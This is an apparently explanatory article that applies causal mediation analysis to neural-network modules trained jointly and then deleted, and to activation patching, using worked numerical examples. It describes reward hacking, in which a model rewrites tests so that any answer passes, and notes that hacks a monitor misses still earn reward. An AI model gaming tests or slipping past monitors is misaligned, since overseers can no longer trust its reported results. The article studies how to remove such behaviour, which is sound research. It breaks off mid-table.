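# What Removing a Jointly Trained Module Measures: Ablation and Causal Mediation Analysis

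## Modules that are trained with a network and removed before use

Several methods for training neural networks add or set aside a group of parameters, train it together with the rest of the network, and delete it before anyone uses the network. This group is called a *module*, and a developer can switch it off without changing the rest of the network. The trained parameters that remain are the *kept weights*. Developers use these methods to remove an unwanted behaviour or dangerous knowledge while keeping the useful things the network learned from the same training. Their main evidence is usually that the network shows the behaviour often with the module and rarely without it. From this they tend to conclude that training localized the behaviour in the module.

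Whether that conclusion follows is a causal question. Causal mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that splits a treatment's effect into a part that passes through an intermediate variable and a part that does not, precisely defines the relevant quantities. Applying these definitions requires knowing what happens in training and what the removal changes.

### Parameters, updates and adapters

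A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters or weights. A language model, for instance, turns a stretch of text into lists of numbers, passes them through a stack of layers that multiply and add, and ends with a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the parameters. For each example the computer works out a loss, a number that is large when the output is bad, and then the gradient, which gives for every parameter the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter alone moved slightly. A gradient update moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

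new value = old value − step size × gradient

In reinforcement learning, the examples are the model's own attempts at a task. A reward function scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring attempts more likely.

The loss depends on the output of the whole network, so the gradient for each parameter depends on the current values of all the others. Two parts trained together therefore adapt to each other, even when this is unintended.

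An adapter is a small set of new parameters added to a trained network. Developers usually freeze the original parameters and train only the adapter. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, attach two adapters of equal size to a pretrained language model, one to keep and one to discard. Each layer of such a model contains a block of artificial neurons called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The adapters widen this block with extra neurons, whose outputs are added to the block's output.

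Addition makes the switch simple. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, write it into the formula for the layer:

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

Here h_in is the layer's input vector, E₁ is the main block, every other E is a module, and each m is 0 or 1, with m₁ always 1. Setting m₂ to 0 removes the second term and leaves every other parameter unchanged. But the next layer receives a different input because the module's contribution is missing from the sum. The remaining weights in later layers may then operate on values that were rare in training.

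A module can be part of the network itself. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserve some of a new network's neurons and attention heads (the components that carry information between positions in the text) before training, then set the parameters of those neurons and heads to zero after training.

### Why developers build a part in order to delete it

The idea predates the current interest in language-model safety. *RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) applied it to systems that answer questions about pictures. These systems tend to ignore the picture. If most bananas in the training data are yellow, for example, "yellow" is a good answer to any question about a banana's colour. *RUBi* added a second branch that received only the question. During training, the main model's score for each answer was multiplied by the branch's output for that answer.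 When the question alone was enough, the branch favoured the right answer, which reduced the loss and made the update to the main model smaller. In the paper's worked example, the loss on a yellow banana falls from 0.22 to 0.06, while the loss on a green banana, where the branch favours the wrong answer, rises from 0.69 to 1.20. The updates to the main model therefore come mostly from examples that require looking at the picture. The branch was removed after training.

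In that case the branch and the main model trained jointly. Other methods finish the module first. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019), the main model trains in an ensemble with a finished model that captures only the bias, and is then used alone. Riché, Tan and colleagues do something similar with language models in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026). They train an adapter on an undesired trait alone, freeze it, and attach it while a second adapter trains on data that show both desired and undesired traits. They discard the first adapter before deployment. A frozen module can affect what the kept weights learn without being changed by them, whereas in joint training each affects the other.

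One current use addresses reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward in a way its developers did not intend, for instance by editing the tests meant to check its code. Developers can use a monitor to flag suspicious attempts and then penalize them, but any hacks the monitor misses still earn reward. In the basic form of their method, GRAFT, Ward and colleagues leave the reward unchanged and use the monitor's flags only to choose which parameters each attempt can update.

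The other main target for removal is dangerous knowledge. Roland and colleagues point out that the knowledge needed to make a vaccine overlaps with the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, so a developer may want to give some users access to virology and withhold it from the rest. The cleanest way would be to train a separate model for each group on data that lacks the material withheld from that group, but this requires a full training run for each version. Their method, GRAM, gives each sensitive field its own module within a single run. Since each module can be kept or removed, four modules yield sixteen possible configurations. The work is preliminary, and Roland and colleagues note that Anthropic, where some of them work, has not applied it to its production models.

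Removable modules are meant to address weaknesses in simpler options. A developer could train on everything and remove hazardous knowledge afterwards, but Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, judge that most of the "unlearning" methods they examined appear to hide such knowledge rather than remove it. A developer could instead filter the training data, but this removes only the examples that somebody has labelled. Advocates of modules hope that a module that specializes on the labelled examples will also absorb much of what the network would otherwise learn from the unlabelled ones.

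### Gradient routing on a batch of two

Most of the recent joint methods rely on *gradient routing*, which lets chosen training examples update only chosen parameters. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) defines it in a general form. For each training example, the developer assigns a weight to every connection in the computation, and the training code multiplies the gradient that flows back along each connection by its weight. Setting every weight to 1 gives ordinary training. In most of the paper's applications, the weights are 0 or 1, and the forward pass, the computation that produces the output, is unchanged.

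Take a model that is learning to solve programming exercises and earns reward when its answer passes the tests. A batch contains two attempts. In the first, the model solved the exercise. In the second, it rewrote the test so that any answer passes, and the monitor flagged it. Both earned reward, so ordinary training would make both more likely. Routing in the manner of Ward and colleagues goes like this:

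1. The model produces both attempts with the module on, and the computer evaluates the loss of each attempt with the module on.
2. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, gives each attempt one gradient for the kept weights and another for the module.
3. The code applies the mask. On the flagged attempt it multiplies the gradient for the kept weights by 0 and the gradient for the module by 2. On the unflagged attempt it changes nothing.
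4. The code adds up what remains and updates both sets of parameters.

With invented numbers for a single kept weight and a single module parameter, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Push on the parameter | Kept weight | Module parameter |
|---|---|---|
| From the unflagged attempt | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| From the flagged attempt | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Sum in ordinary training | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Sum with routing | 0.4 | 1.2 |

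The doubling compensates for the mask, which discards about half of the total gradient from a flagged attempt when the two adapters are of equal size. Without the doubling, training would reinforce flagged behaviour more weakly than unflagged behaviour, and the monitor would indirectly become a reward signal. Adam, the standard optimizer, also needs a correction. It scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, which would undo much of the masking and doubling, so Ward and colleagues compute that scale from the gradients before masking.

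The mask only partly separates what the module learns from what the kept weights learn. A flagged attempt still runs through the kept weights, so the module's update is fitted to a network that contains them. If the monitor misses a hack, that attempt updates the kept weights like any other unflagged attempt. Honest attempts also update the module, so part of the useful skill can end up there and be lost when the module is removed.

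The four steps also never train the network with the module off, which is how people will use it. Developers commonly add such training. Ward and colleagues run some batches with only the kept adapter, in a separate environment that offers no opportunity to cheat. Shilov and colleagues sort their data three ways. Examples that clearly belong to the unwanted field update only the module, and uncertain examples update everything. Clearly harmless examples run with the module set to zero, so they update only the kept weights. Roland and colleagues let the developer choose how strict the separation is. A text from a sensitive field always updates its module, and it updates the main parameters with a probability that the developer sets.

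Where the gradients are masked also matters. Cloud and colleagues block them at the outputs of neurons or layers. According to Shilov and colleagues, this alters the gradients of the remaining parameters and still lets flagged examples update some of the kept weights. Their own method computes every gradient normally, then sets the gradients of the kept weights to zero for flagged examples.

### Two experiments called ablation

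Developers call the final deletion an *ablation*, a word machine-learning researchers use for two different experiments. In the usual ablation study, researchers retrain the system from scratch without one component and compare the result with the full system. The other experiment borrows from brain research, where scientists damage tissue and see which abilities suffer. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) uses the term in this second sense and applies the method to the units of a network. Both senses can appear in the same paper. For example, Ward and colleagues ablate the unwanted adapter by switching it off after training, and in an appendix they ablate the module-off batches by rerunning the training without them.

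*Deployment ablation* is the removal of a trained module before the network goes into use, without retraining the remaining weights. Those weights keep the values they reached while training alongside the module. Training the network without the module from the start would generally have produced different values.

Some procedures combine deletion with further training. In their language-model experiments on removing knowledge, Cloud and colleagues delete part of the network and then train the rest very briefly on harmless text to repair the damage. Comparing the network before the deletion with the network after the repair therefore measures the combined effect of the deletion and the extra training.

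### The ablation contrast and what people infer from it

Write Y(k, m) for the rate of the behaviour in a network with kept weights k and module state m. The state m = 1 means that the module is on, with the parameter values that training gave it, and m = 0 means that it is off. Y might be the share of programming exercises on which the model tampers with the tests. Where the target is knowledge, researchers often measure how well the network predicts text from the field, and Y is then a score of that sort. The *ablation contrast* is the difference

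Y(k, 1) − Y(k, 0)

Suppose a model tampers on 400 of 1,000 exercises with the module on and on 30 with it off. Then Y(k, 1) is 0.40, Y(k, 0) is 0.03, and the contrast is 0.37. Apart from sampling noise, switching the module on or off accounts for this difference, because the kept weights are the same in both terms and the exercises can be the same too.

When removing the module reduces a behaviour, people usually go further and infer that the behaviour was in the module and that training had kept it out of the remaining weights. Ward and colleagues describe their method this way, writing that it "designates where [behaviours] are learned". Roland and colleagues make a different claim, that a network with a module removed approximates one trained on filtered data. Their claim compares two networks with different training histories rather than locating a behaviour within one, but people cite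 the same drop in behaviour as support for both claims.

The drop in tampering from 0.40 to 0.03 could mislead in at least two cases. The kept weights might have learned how to rewrite a test file, while the module supplies only the tendency to do it. Removing the module would then nearly eliminate the tampering but leave the ability in the network. Alternatively, the tampering might never have arisen without the module's extra parameters, in which case removing the module only fixes a problem that it had created.

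The 0.40 is the rate in a configuration that nobody meant to deploy. A developer who wants to know whether the module was worth using would compare the deployed network with one trained on the same data without a module (a *no-module run*), one trained without the data that teach the behaviour (a *filtered run*), or one trained with the same module but with no data routed to it, and the module removed at the end (an *unrouted control*). Each of these networks has its own kept weights, whereas the contrast contains only k, so the fall from 0.40 to 0.03 does not compare the deployed network with any of them.

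## Direct effects, indirect effects and interaction

Each comparison in the tampering example is the difference between two outcomes, and its meaning depends on which two are chosen. Epidemiologists and computer scientists worked out the main choices with medical treatments in mind.

### A drug, a headache and some aspirin

In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2001) considers a drug that treats a disease but causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may act on the disease or change how well the drug works. The drug is the *treatment*, the amount of aspirin is the *mediator*, and the course of the disease is the *outcome*. The drug can therefore affect the disease directly and through the aspirin.

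Let a be 1 if a patient gets the drug and 0 if not. M(a) is the number of aspirin tablets the patient would take each day under treatment a. Y(a, m) is the number of points the patient would improve on some scale if a doctor set the treatment to a and the daily aspirin to m tablets. Statisticians call such quantities *potential outcomes*, meaning the values a variable would take under stated conditions, whether or not those conditions occur.

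With invented numbers, suppose that patients take one tablet a day without the drug and three with it, so M(0) = 1 and M(1) = 3, and that

Y(a, m) = 10 + 20a + 3m + 4am

Patients improve by 10 points with neither medicine. The drug adds 20, each tablet adds 3, and each tablet adds a further 4 in a patient who is also on the drug. All patients are alike for the moment. Two treatments and two amounts of aspirin give four outcomes:

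| | Aspirin as without the drug (1 tablet) | Aspirin as with the drug (3 tablets) |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | Y(0, M(0)) = 13 | Y(0, M(1)) = 19 |
| Drug | Y(1, M(0)) = 37 | Y(1, M(1)) = 51 |

The *total effect* compares a patient on the drug with the same patient off it and lets aspirin use change with the treatment, which gives 51 − 13 = 38. A randomized trial can estimate its average, since both outcomes occur without further intervention. The 37 and the 19 are harder to obtain. Each combines one treatment with the amount of aspirin the patient would take under the other, so statisticians call them cross-world outcomes.

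### Holding the mediator still, or holding the treatment still

The simplest direct effect is the *controlled direct effect*, the drug's effect when the mediator is fixed at the same value m for everyone. It equals Y(1, m) − Y(0, m), which here is 20 + 4m. It is 20 if the doctor forbids aspirin, 24 at one tablet and 32 at three, so anyone who reports it has to state the aspirin level. Subtracting it from the total effect gives the *portion eliminated*, the part of the drug's effect that disappears when the doctor fixes the aspirin at that level. With aspirin forbidden, that is 38 − 20 = 18.

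The other direct effects leave the mediator at a value the patient would have reached naturally. The *pure direct effect* uses the patient's aspirin intake without the drug, and the *total direct effect* uses the intake with it. Here they match the controlled direct effects at one and three tablets only because intake doesn't vary between patients. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. This patient's pure direct effect is zero because they would take no aspirin without the drug, but the controlled direct effect with aspirin present is not zero.

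The two kinds of direct effect suit different decisions. A doctor considering whether to tell every patient to take a fixed dose of aspirin needs the controlled direct effect at that dose. A manufacturer who plans to stop the drug from causing headaches needs the average pure direct effect, since each patient would then take only as much aspirin as before starting the drug.

Indirect effects need a different approach, because fixing the aspirin blocks the indirect path but there is no variable to fix that would block the direct one. Pearl instead holds the treatment fixed and changes the mediator to the value it would have had under the other treatment. The *pure indirect effect* is the result of making this change in untreated patients, who get no drug but take as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. The *total indirect effect* is the result of making the same change in treated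 patients.

| Effect | Difference | Drug example |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 51 − 13 = 38 |
| Pure direct effect | Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 37 − 13 = 24 |
| Total direct effect | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)) | 51 − 19 = 32 |
| Pure indirect effect | Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 19 − 13 = 6 |
| Total indirect effect | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) | 51 − 37 = 14 |

### The eight points that belong to both paths

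The pure direct and pure indirect effects add up to 30, which is 8 short of the total effect. The total direct and total indirect effects add up to 46, which is 8 too many. The 8 is the *interaction*, the part of the joint effect that is not the sum of the separate effects:

interaction = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(1)) + Y(0, M(0)) = 51 − 37 − 19 + 13 = 8

Writing each effect out in terms of the four outcomes and cancelling gives three identities, which hold whatever the numbers are:

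- total effect = pure direct + pure indirect + interaction (38 = 24 + 6 + 8)
- total direct effect = pure direct + interaction (32 = 24 + 8)
- total indirect effect = pure indirect + interaction (14 = 6 + 8)

The 8 points come from the last term in the formula for Y. The drug leads the patient to take two more tablets, and each tablet adds 4 extra points in someone on the drug. These points depend on the drug both causing the headache and combining with the aspirin. They count as indirect in the split 24 + 14 and as direct in the split 32 + 6. Both splits add up to 38, so the arithmetic doesn't determine which path the points belong to.

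Interaction can also be negative. If each tablet took away 4 points in a treated patient instead of adding 4, the pure indirect effect would still be 6, but the interaction would be −8 and the total indirect effect −2, so the extra aspirin would help untreated patients and harm treated ones.

*Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes a four-way decomposition, proposed by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, that also divides the pure direct effect. It starts from the controlled direct effect at a reference level of the mediator, here zero tablets. The pure direct effect of 24 is the sum of this controlled effect, 20, and a *reference interaction* of 4, which arises because the drug combines with the one tablet that the patient would have taken anyway. The 8 points are called the *mediated interaction*, and the total effect is 38 = 20 + 4 + 8 + 6.

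Forbidding aspirin eliminates 18 points of the effect, which is everything except the 20. This portion eliminated is larger than the total indirect effect of 14 points, so removing a mediator can eliminate more of an effect than passes through it.

In *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) argue that mediated interaction can have a clinical meaning. Statisticians have often treated it as a nuisance because it blurs the line between direct and indirect effects. The paper's first example is acid reflux, which inflames the esophagus and can thereby lead to cancer. In their simplified account, the inflammation heals if the reflux stops, so it leads to cancer only while the reflux continues, and the whole effect is mediated interaction. Strong radiation has a pure indirect effect on fertility, because it damages the gonads irreversibly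 and the damage causes infertility even after the exposure has ended. Stopping the exposure late therefore helps only the patient with reflux.

### One name for two effects

The terms *pure* and *total* come from Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*. Pearl adopted their pure direct effect and renamed it the *natural direct effect*, as Robins and Richardson (2010) recount in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*. Pearl's *natural indirect effect* holds the treatment at its untreated value, so it is the pure indirect effect, which is 6 in the example. Other authors, such as Andrews and Didelez (2020) in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, define the natural indirect effect with the treatment switched on, which gives 14.

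Anyone who takes the natural direct effect from one source and the natural indirect effect from another can omit the interaction or count it twice. Pearl's pair adds up to 30, while the total effect is 38. Pearl says that the two need not sum to the total effect, though they do in linear systems, which have no interaction. In other systems, one of the two has to be defined for the reverse change, from drug to no drug, to recover the total. The natural direct effect of that reverse change is 19 − 51 = −32, and subtracting it from the natural indirect effect of 6 gives 38.

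Verbal definitions do not show whether the natural indirect effect is the 6 or the 14. *Causal mediation analysis*, an overview for practitioners, describes it as the part of the effect that passes through the mediator, which fits both numbers. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* avoids the ambiguity by writing "pure natural" or "total natural" each time. The shorter terms "pure" and "total" also avoid it.

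### What a study of people has to assume

Robins and Greenland showed that randomizing the treatment is not enough to separate direct from indirect effects, even in a crossover trial, where each person goes through both conditions in turn. They also showed that adjusting for the intermediate variable, the most common way to estimate a direct effect, can be biased.

Researchers therefore add assumptions. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) lists four, each of which has to hold among people with the same measured background characteristics:

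1. No unmeasured factor affects both the treatment and the outcome.
2. No unmeasured factor affects both the mediator and the outcome.
3. No unmeasured factor affects both the treatment and the mediator.
4. The outcome a person would have under one treatment, at any fixed level of the mediator, is statistically independent of the mediator value that the person would have under the other treatment.

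Randomizing the treatment takes care of assumptions 1 and 3. Randomizing the mediator as well would take care of assumption 2, and the controlled direct effect needs only assumptions 1 and 2. The fourth is *cross-world independence*, and according to the textbook no physical experiment can ensure it. If all four hold, the missing average follows from Pearl's mediation formula:

average of Y(1, M(0)) = sum over m of (average Y among treated people with M = m) × (share of untreated people with M = m)

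An invented example shows how much depends on assumption 4. Suppose half of all patients are responders, who recover if they get the drug together with aspirin, and nobody else ever recovers. On the drug, responders and non-responders are equally likely to take aspirin. Without the drug, half of all patients take aspirin, and they are exactly the responders in one town and exactly the non-responders in another.

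In the first town, the pure direct effect on the recovery rate is 50 percentage points, because all the responders recover if everyone gets the drug and each patient's aspirin is left unchanged. In the second town the effect is zero, but the mediation formula gives 25 points in both. As long as nobody can tell in advance who is a responder, a trial that gives each patient one combination of drug and aspirin has the same results in both towns, so no such trial could reveal the error.

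Applied researchers often take assumption 4 to mean that the treatment must not affect any other variable that influences both the mediator and the outcome. Andrews and Didelez show that checking for such variables is not enough. They use the example of knee replacement, which can improve quality of life partly by letting people walk faster. Suppose some people carry a gene variant that wears down the knee joint and also causes bad scars after surgery. Without surgery, the variant affects quality of life only by making carriers walk more slowly. With surgery, the artificial joint makes the variant irrelevant to walking speed, but the scars lower carriers' quality of life. The variant therefore does not confound walking speed and quality of life in either condition, so the ordinary checks do not reveal a problem. Yet it links walking speed without surgery to quality of life with surgery, which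 assumption 4 rules out.

The variant is hypothetical, and Andrews and Didelez used simulations to see how much error such a factor could cause. Over 327,680 combinations of settings with a yes-or-no outcome, the mediation formula missed the true effects by at most 0.04. The effects were small too, so the relative error could be large. In one of the worst cases, the pure direct effect was −0.055 and the formula gave −0.017, an error of almost 70%. Without the cross-world assumption, the data in that case were compatible with any value from −0.424 to 0.566.

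Some critics reject natural effects altogether. Robins and Richardson describe the objection that a theory is not scientific if it assigns a value to a quantity that no experiment could check. Robins and Richardson themselves take a milder position. They show that Pearl's examples of useful natural effects tacitly assume a more detailed causal model, in which someone could alter one part of the treatment and leave the rest alone. For example, if a manufacturer can make a version of the pill that doesn't cause the headache, an ordinary trial can test it, and the cross-world outcome becomes the result of a real intervention. The effect is harder to interpret when nobody can say what the altered treatment would be.

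Andrews and Didelez accept that the assumption is untestable but still think the analysis is worthwhile if researchers defend the assumption case by case. Researchers can instead give each person a mediator value drawn at random from a group's distribution, rather than that person's own value. This avoids cross-world outcomes, but the resulting direct and indirect effects may not sum to the total effect. Researchers can also argue that interaction is absent. If the treatment's effect on each person is the same at every level of the mediator, the pure and total direct effects are equal and assumption 4 is unnecessary. *Semiparametric causal mediation analysis with high-dimensional mediators* (2026) still uses the assumption, listing it separately from the other conditions and calling it untestable.

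### Why a network can supply the missing outcomes

Robins and Richardson, following Robins and Greenland, describe an experiment that would measure the cross-world outcome directly. The experimenter withholds the treatment, records the mediator, and returns each subject to their state before the experiment. The experimenter then gives the treatment, sets the mediator to the recorded value, and observes the outcome. This is usually impossible with people, most obviously when the outcome is death.

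Measuring Y(1, M(0)) directly is routine in a trained neural network. Running the network on an input does not change its parameters, so every run starts from the same state. A researcher can run one input, save the numbers that a component produced, then run a second input and overwrite the component's numbers with the saved ones. The result is Y(1, M(0)) for that pair of inputs. The other three outcomes need one run each, and the four together give the interaction. Confounding is not a problem, because the researcher sets both the treatment and the mediator. But when the treatment is a choice about how to train the network, each further outcome may require another training run.

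### Activation patching

Interpretability researchers, who study which parts of a network produce a given behaviour, call this overwriting *activation patching*. They start with a clean prompt, on which the network shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, altered so that the network no longer shows it. The treatment is the change from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. The mediator is the output of one component, such as an attention head, and the direct path includes every route from the prompt to the network's output that bypasses that component. A transformer, the design behind current language models, always has such a path because each layer adds its output to its input and passes on the sum.

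There are two ways to patch a component. *Noising* means running the clean prompt and replacing the component's output with its output from the corrupted prompt. *Denoising* means running the corrupted prompt and replacing the component's output with its output from the clean prompt. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), noising identifies the activations necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising identifies those sufficient to restore it.

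Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, work out which effects these are. Noising measures Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)), the total indirect effect. Denoising measures Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)), the pure indirect effect. The results differ by exactly the interaction, as 14 and 6 did for the aspirin. (The paper calls the total indirect effect the natural indirect effect, and a footnote points out that Pearl's definition is different.)

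Two small circuits show how noising and denoising can disagree. Suppose the behaviour scores 1 when present and 0 when absent, and either of two components is enough to produce it. Noising one component changes nothing because the other still works, while denoising one fully restores the behaviour. The total indirect effect is 0, the pure indirect effect is 1 and the interaction is −1. If the behaviour needs both components, noising one destroys it and denoising one restores nothing, so the interaction is +1. Heimersheim and Nanda had already traced the disagreement between the methods to these OR and AND arrangements, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat as special cases of interaction.

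### How large the interaction can be

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove what limits the size of the interaction. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B the change in everything that bypasses it. The network adds the component's output to what bypasses it, and the layers above turn the sum into a score. The four outcomes are the scores at the corners of a parallelogram with sides δ_M and δ_B.

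The interaction compares two moves along δ_M, one made with the bypass in its clean state and one with the bypass in its corrupted state. If the slope of the score is the same in both places, the moves have equal effects and the interaction is zero. A difference requires the slope along δ_M to change on the way across δ_B, and second derivatives measure changes of slope. Integrating over the parallelogram gives

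interaction = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B

|interaction| ≤ length of δ_M × length of δ_B × greatest curvature on the parallelogram

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives, averaged over the parallelogram. In the aspirin example, which is the simplest case, the treatment changes by 1, the mediator changes by 2 tablets, and the curvature is constant at 4, so the interaction is 1 × 2 × 4 = 8.

There is no interaction if the component or its bypass gives the same output on both prompts, or if the later layers merely add the two contributions. Researchers compile small transformers from written programs to test interpretability methods. The compiler gives each program variable a separate space, so most contributions simply add. This explains why Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component in 99 of 129 such programs. Good results on these programs are therefore little evidence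 that a method can handle interaction.

The bound is an upper limit, so a large change of prompt need not produce a large interaction, though in trained models it often does. The researchers ranked all attention heads by their total indirect effects and again by their pure indirect effects, then computed the rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders agree completely and near 0 when they are unrelated.

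| Task | Change in the corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a verb to its subject | One word, singular or plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Naming the indirect object | The two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Naming the indirect object | All names replaced | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Naming the indirect object | All names replaced | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
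| Choosing a later year | A more different prompt | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Choosing a later year | A more different prompt | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The two rows for the indirect object in GPT-2 small are the most informative. They share a model and a task, but changing the corrupted prompt lowers the correlation from 0.919 to 0.509. The importance of a head therefore depends partly on the comparison prompt. The correlation also falls in larger models, which is worrying because GPT-2 XL is itself tiny by current standards. However, the bound does not explain this fall, and the table covers only a few models.

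### The indirect-object circuit

In the indirect-object task, the network predicts the last word of sentences like "When Anna and Paul went to the shop, Paul gave a book to". The performance measure is the *logit difference*, which is the network's raw score for the right name, Anna, minus its score for the wrong one, Paul. Earlier researchers identified 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small as the circuit for this task and worked out what each group of heads does, partly by knocking out whole groups together, a method that has since become rare. Their labels provide a check on patching that does not depend on ranking heads one at a time.

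Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched every head on 1,000 pairs of prompts, replacing all names in the corrupted prompts. The most important head by pure indirect effect is a "name mover", a head that copies the correct name to the output. Patching its clean output into a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575. Its interaction is −2.281, so its effect under noising is only 0.294, which ranks it twelfth. Another name mover falls from second place to 142nd because an interaction of −1.558 turns its effect of 1.085 into −0.473, so it looks harmful under noising alone even though it copies the correct name.

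Ranking heads by denoising has the opposite problem. Nine heads detect that a name occurs twice or pass on where it occurs. All nine rank in the top 26 by noising, but only one does by denoising, which shows almost no effect for them. The corrupted prompts contain no repeated name, so restoring these heads' clean outputs has little effect when everything else comes from a corrupted run. These figures are averages, and for 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the pure indirect effect varies across prompts by more than its average size.

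When researchers noise a group of heads together, the total effect is the sum of the single-head effects plus a *cross-interaction* for every pair and every larger subset of heads. A group of 10 heads has 1,013 of these interaction terms, and patching heads one at a time measures none of them.

Ablating a head here means replacing its output with the one it produces on the corrupted prompt. Ablating the 26 circuit heads lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads, including those 26, lowers it by only 3.68. Ablating just the 26 has the larger effect on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few unusual prompts don't explain the result.

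The other 118 heads account for the difference. With the circuit intact, ablating them lowers the score by 1.44, so they help. With the circuit already ablated, ablating them raises the score by 1.08, so in that condition they push the network towards the wrong name. The cross-interaction between the circuit and the rest is −2.52, and 4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 gives the 3.68, apart from rounding. How much those 118 heads contribute therefore depends on which other components are active.

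### Nuisance or diagnostic

Following Ikram and VanderWeele, Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose reporting the interaction as a finding in its own right. They argue against treating it as contamination and looking for a measure without it. Denoising already removes the interaction with the rest of the network from a single head's effect, but it misses the heads that detect repeated names. Methods guaranteed to account for all the interactions would have to search through combinations of components, which is infeasible in large models. A large interaction is a sign that a head's measured importance depends on the prompts, and that a ranking built one head at a time may miss mechanisms that appear only when several heads change together.

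In the indirect-object circuit, the sign of the interaction also varies with a head's function. It is negative for the name movers and most of their backups, whose contribution shrinks when the rest of the network processes the clean prompt. It is positive for the heads that detect repeated names, which need other heads to use their output, and for two heads that push towards the wrong name.

This is good evidence that interaction is more than noise, but the case is favourable because the heads in this circuit fall into clear groups that researchers already knew. Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge that when a function is spread over many components, the interactions would mix several relationships and be hard to interpret.

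A head's interaction with the whole network does not identify the components responsible for it. Researchers had to ablate the heads together to find those components. Four backup heads behave like name movers and have negative interactions, which suggests that they duplicate the name movers' work. If so, each should have a larger effect once the name movers are ablated, but for three of the four, the effect changes by at most 0.02. A different backup head has an interaction of only −0.07, yet its effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are ablated.

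## Which effect a module ablation measures

Activation patching compares runs of one trained network, and the treatment is a change of prompt. Developers who train a network with a module and then delete it usually want to know the effect of something that happened during training. The treatment could then be the module's presence in training or the data that teach the unwanted behaviour. Comparing the network with and without the module measures a different effect in each case, and neither measurement is complete without another training run.

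### The module as treatment

If the module is the treatment, the kept weights are the mediator. Training with the module changes the final values of these weights, which still affect behaviour after the module is removed. K⁺ denotes the kept weights from a run with the module, and K⁻ denotes the corresponding weights from a no-module run on the same data. M now denotes the trained module instead of the mediator, and a 0 in its place means the module is off.

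Suppose a model tampers with the tests on 40% of programming exercises when its module is on and on 5% when it is off. A second model trained without the module tampers on 60%, and attaching the first model's module to it raises the rate to 70%.

| | Module on | Module off |
|---|---|---|
| Kept weights from the run with the module | Y(K⁺, M) = 0.40 | Y(K⁺, 0) = 0.05 |
| Kept weights from the no-module run | Y(K⁻, M) = 0.70 | Y(K⁻, 0) = 0.60 |

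The ablation contrast is the difference along the top row, 0.35. It is a total direct effect because the treatment changes while the mediator stays at its treated value.

A developer deciding whether to use the method needs the right-hand column. The deployed network tampers at the rate Y(K⁺, 0). If the developer had never added a module, the rate would have been Y(K⁻, 0). We call the difference the *policy effect* because it compares two policies open to the developer. Here it is 0.05 − 0.60 = −0.55. The module is off in both terms and only the kept weights change, so the policy effect is a pure indirect effect.

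| Effect of the module | Difference | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(K⁺, M) − Y(K⁻, 0) | −0.20 |
| Total direct effect (ablation contrast) | Y(K⁺, M) − Y(K⁺, 0) | 0.35 |
| Pure indirect effect (policy effect) | Y(K⁺, 0) − Y(K⁻, 0) | −0.55 |
| Pure direct effect | Y(K⁻, M) − Y(K⁻, 0) | 0.10 |
| Total indirect effect | Y(K⁺, M) − Y(K⁻, M) | −0.30 |
| Interaction | Y(K⁺, M) − Y(K⁻, M) − Y(K⁺, 0) + Y(K⁻, 0) | 0.25 |

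The interaction is large because the module adds 35 points when used with weights that were trained with it, but only 10 with weights that were trained without it.

The contrast and the policy effect share the term Y(K⁺, 0). The other half of the policy effect, Y(K⁻, 0), belongs to a network that someone who only ablates has never trained, and no amount of further testing of the ablated network will reveal it. The size of the resulting error follows by subtraction. Write the benefit as a reduction, Y(K⁻, 0) − Y(K⁺, 0), and take it away from the contrast:

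contrast − reduction = Y(K⁺, M) − Y(K⁻, 0) = total effect

In the example, 0.35 − 0.55 = −0.20. The contrast therefore equals the benefit only if the network with its module on misbehaves exactly as often as the no-module run. Reading the contrast as the benefit means using the module-on network as a stand-in for ordinary training. The two runs share the same data and reward, but the module adds parameters and the routing changes which parameters each example updates. In reinforcement learning, the module also influences the attempts the model learns from.

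### The same contrast with no benefit

Now change one number. Let the no-module run tamper on 5% of exercises instead of 60%, and leave the run with the module as it was:

| Rate in the no-module run | Ablation contrast | Policy effect |
|---|---|---|
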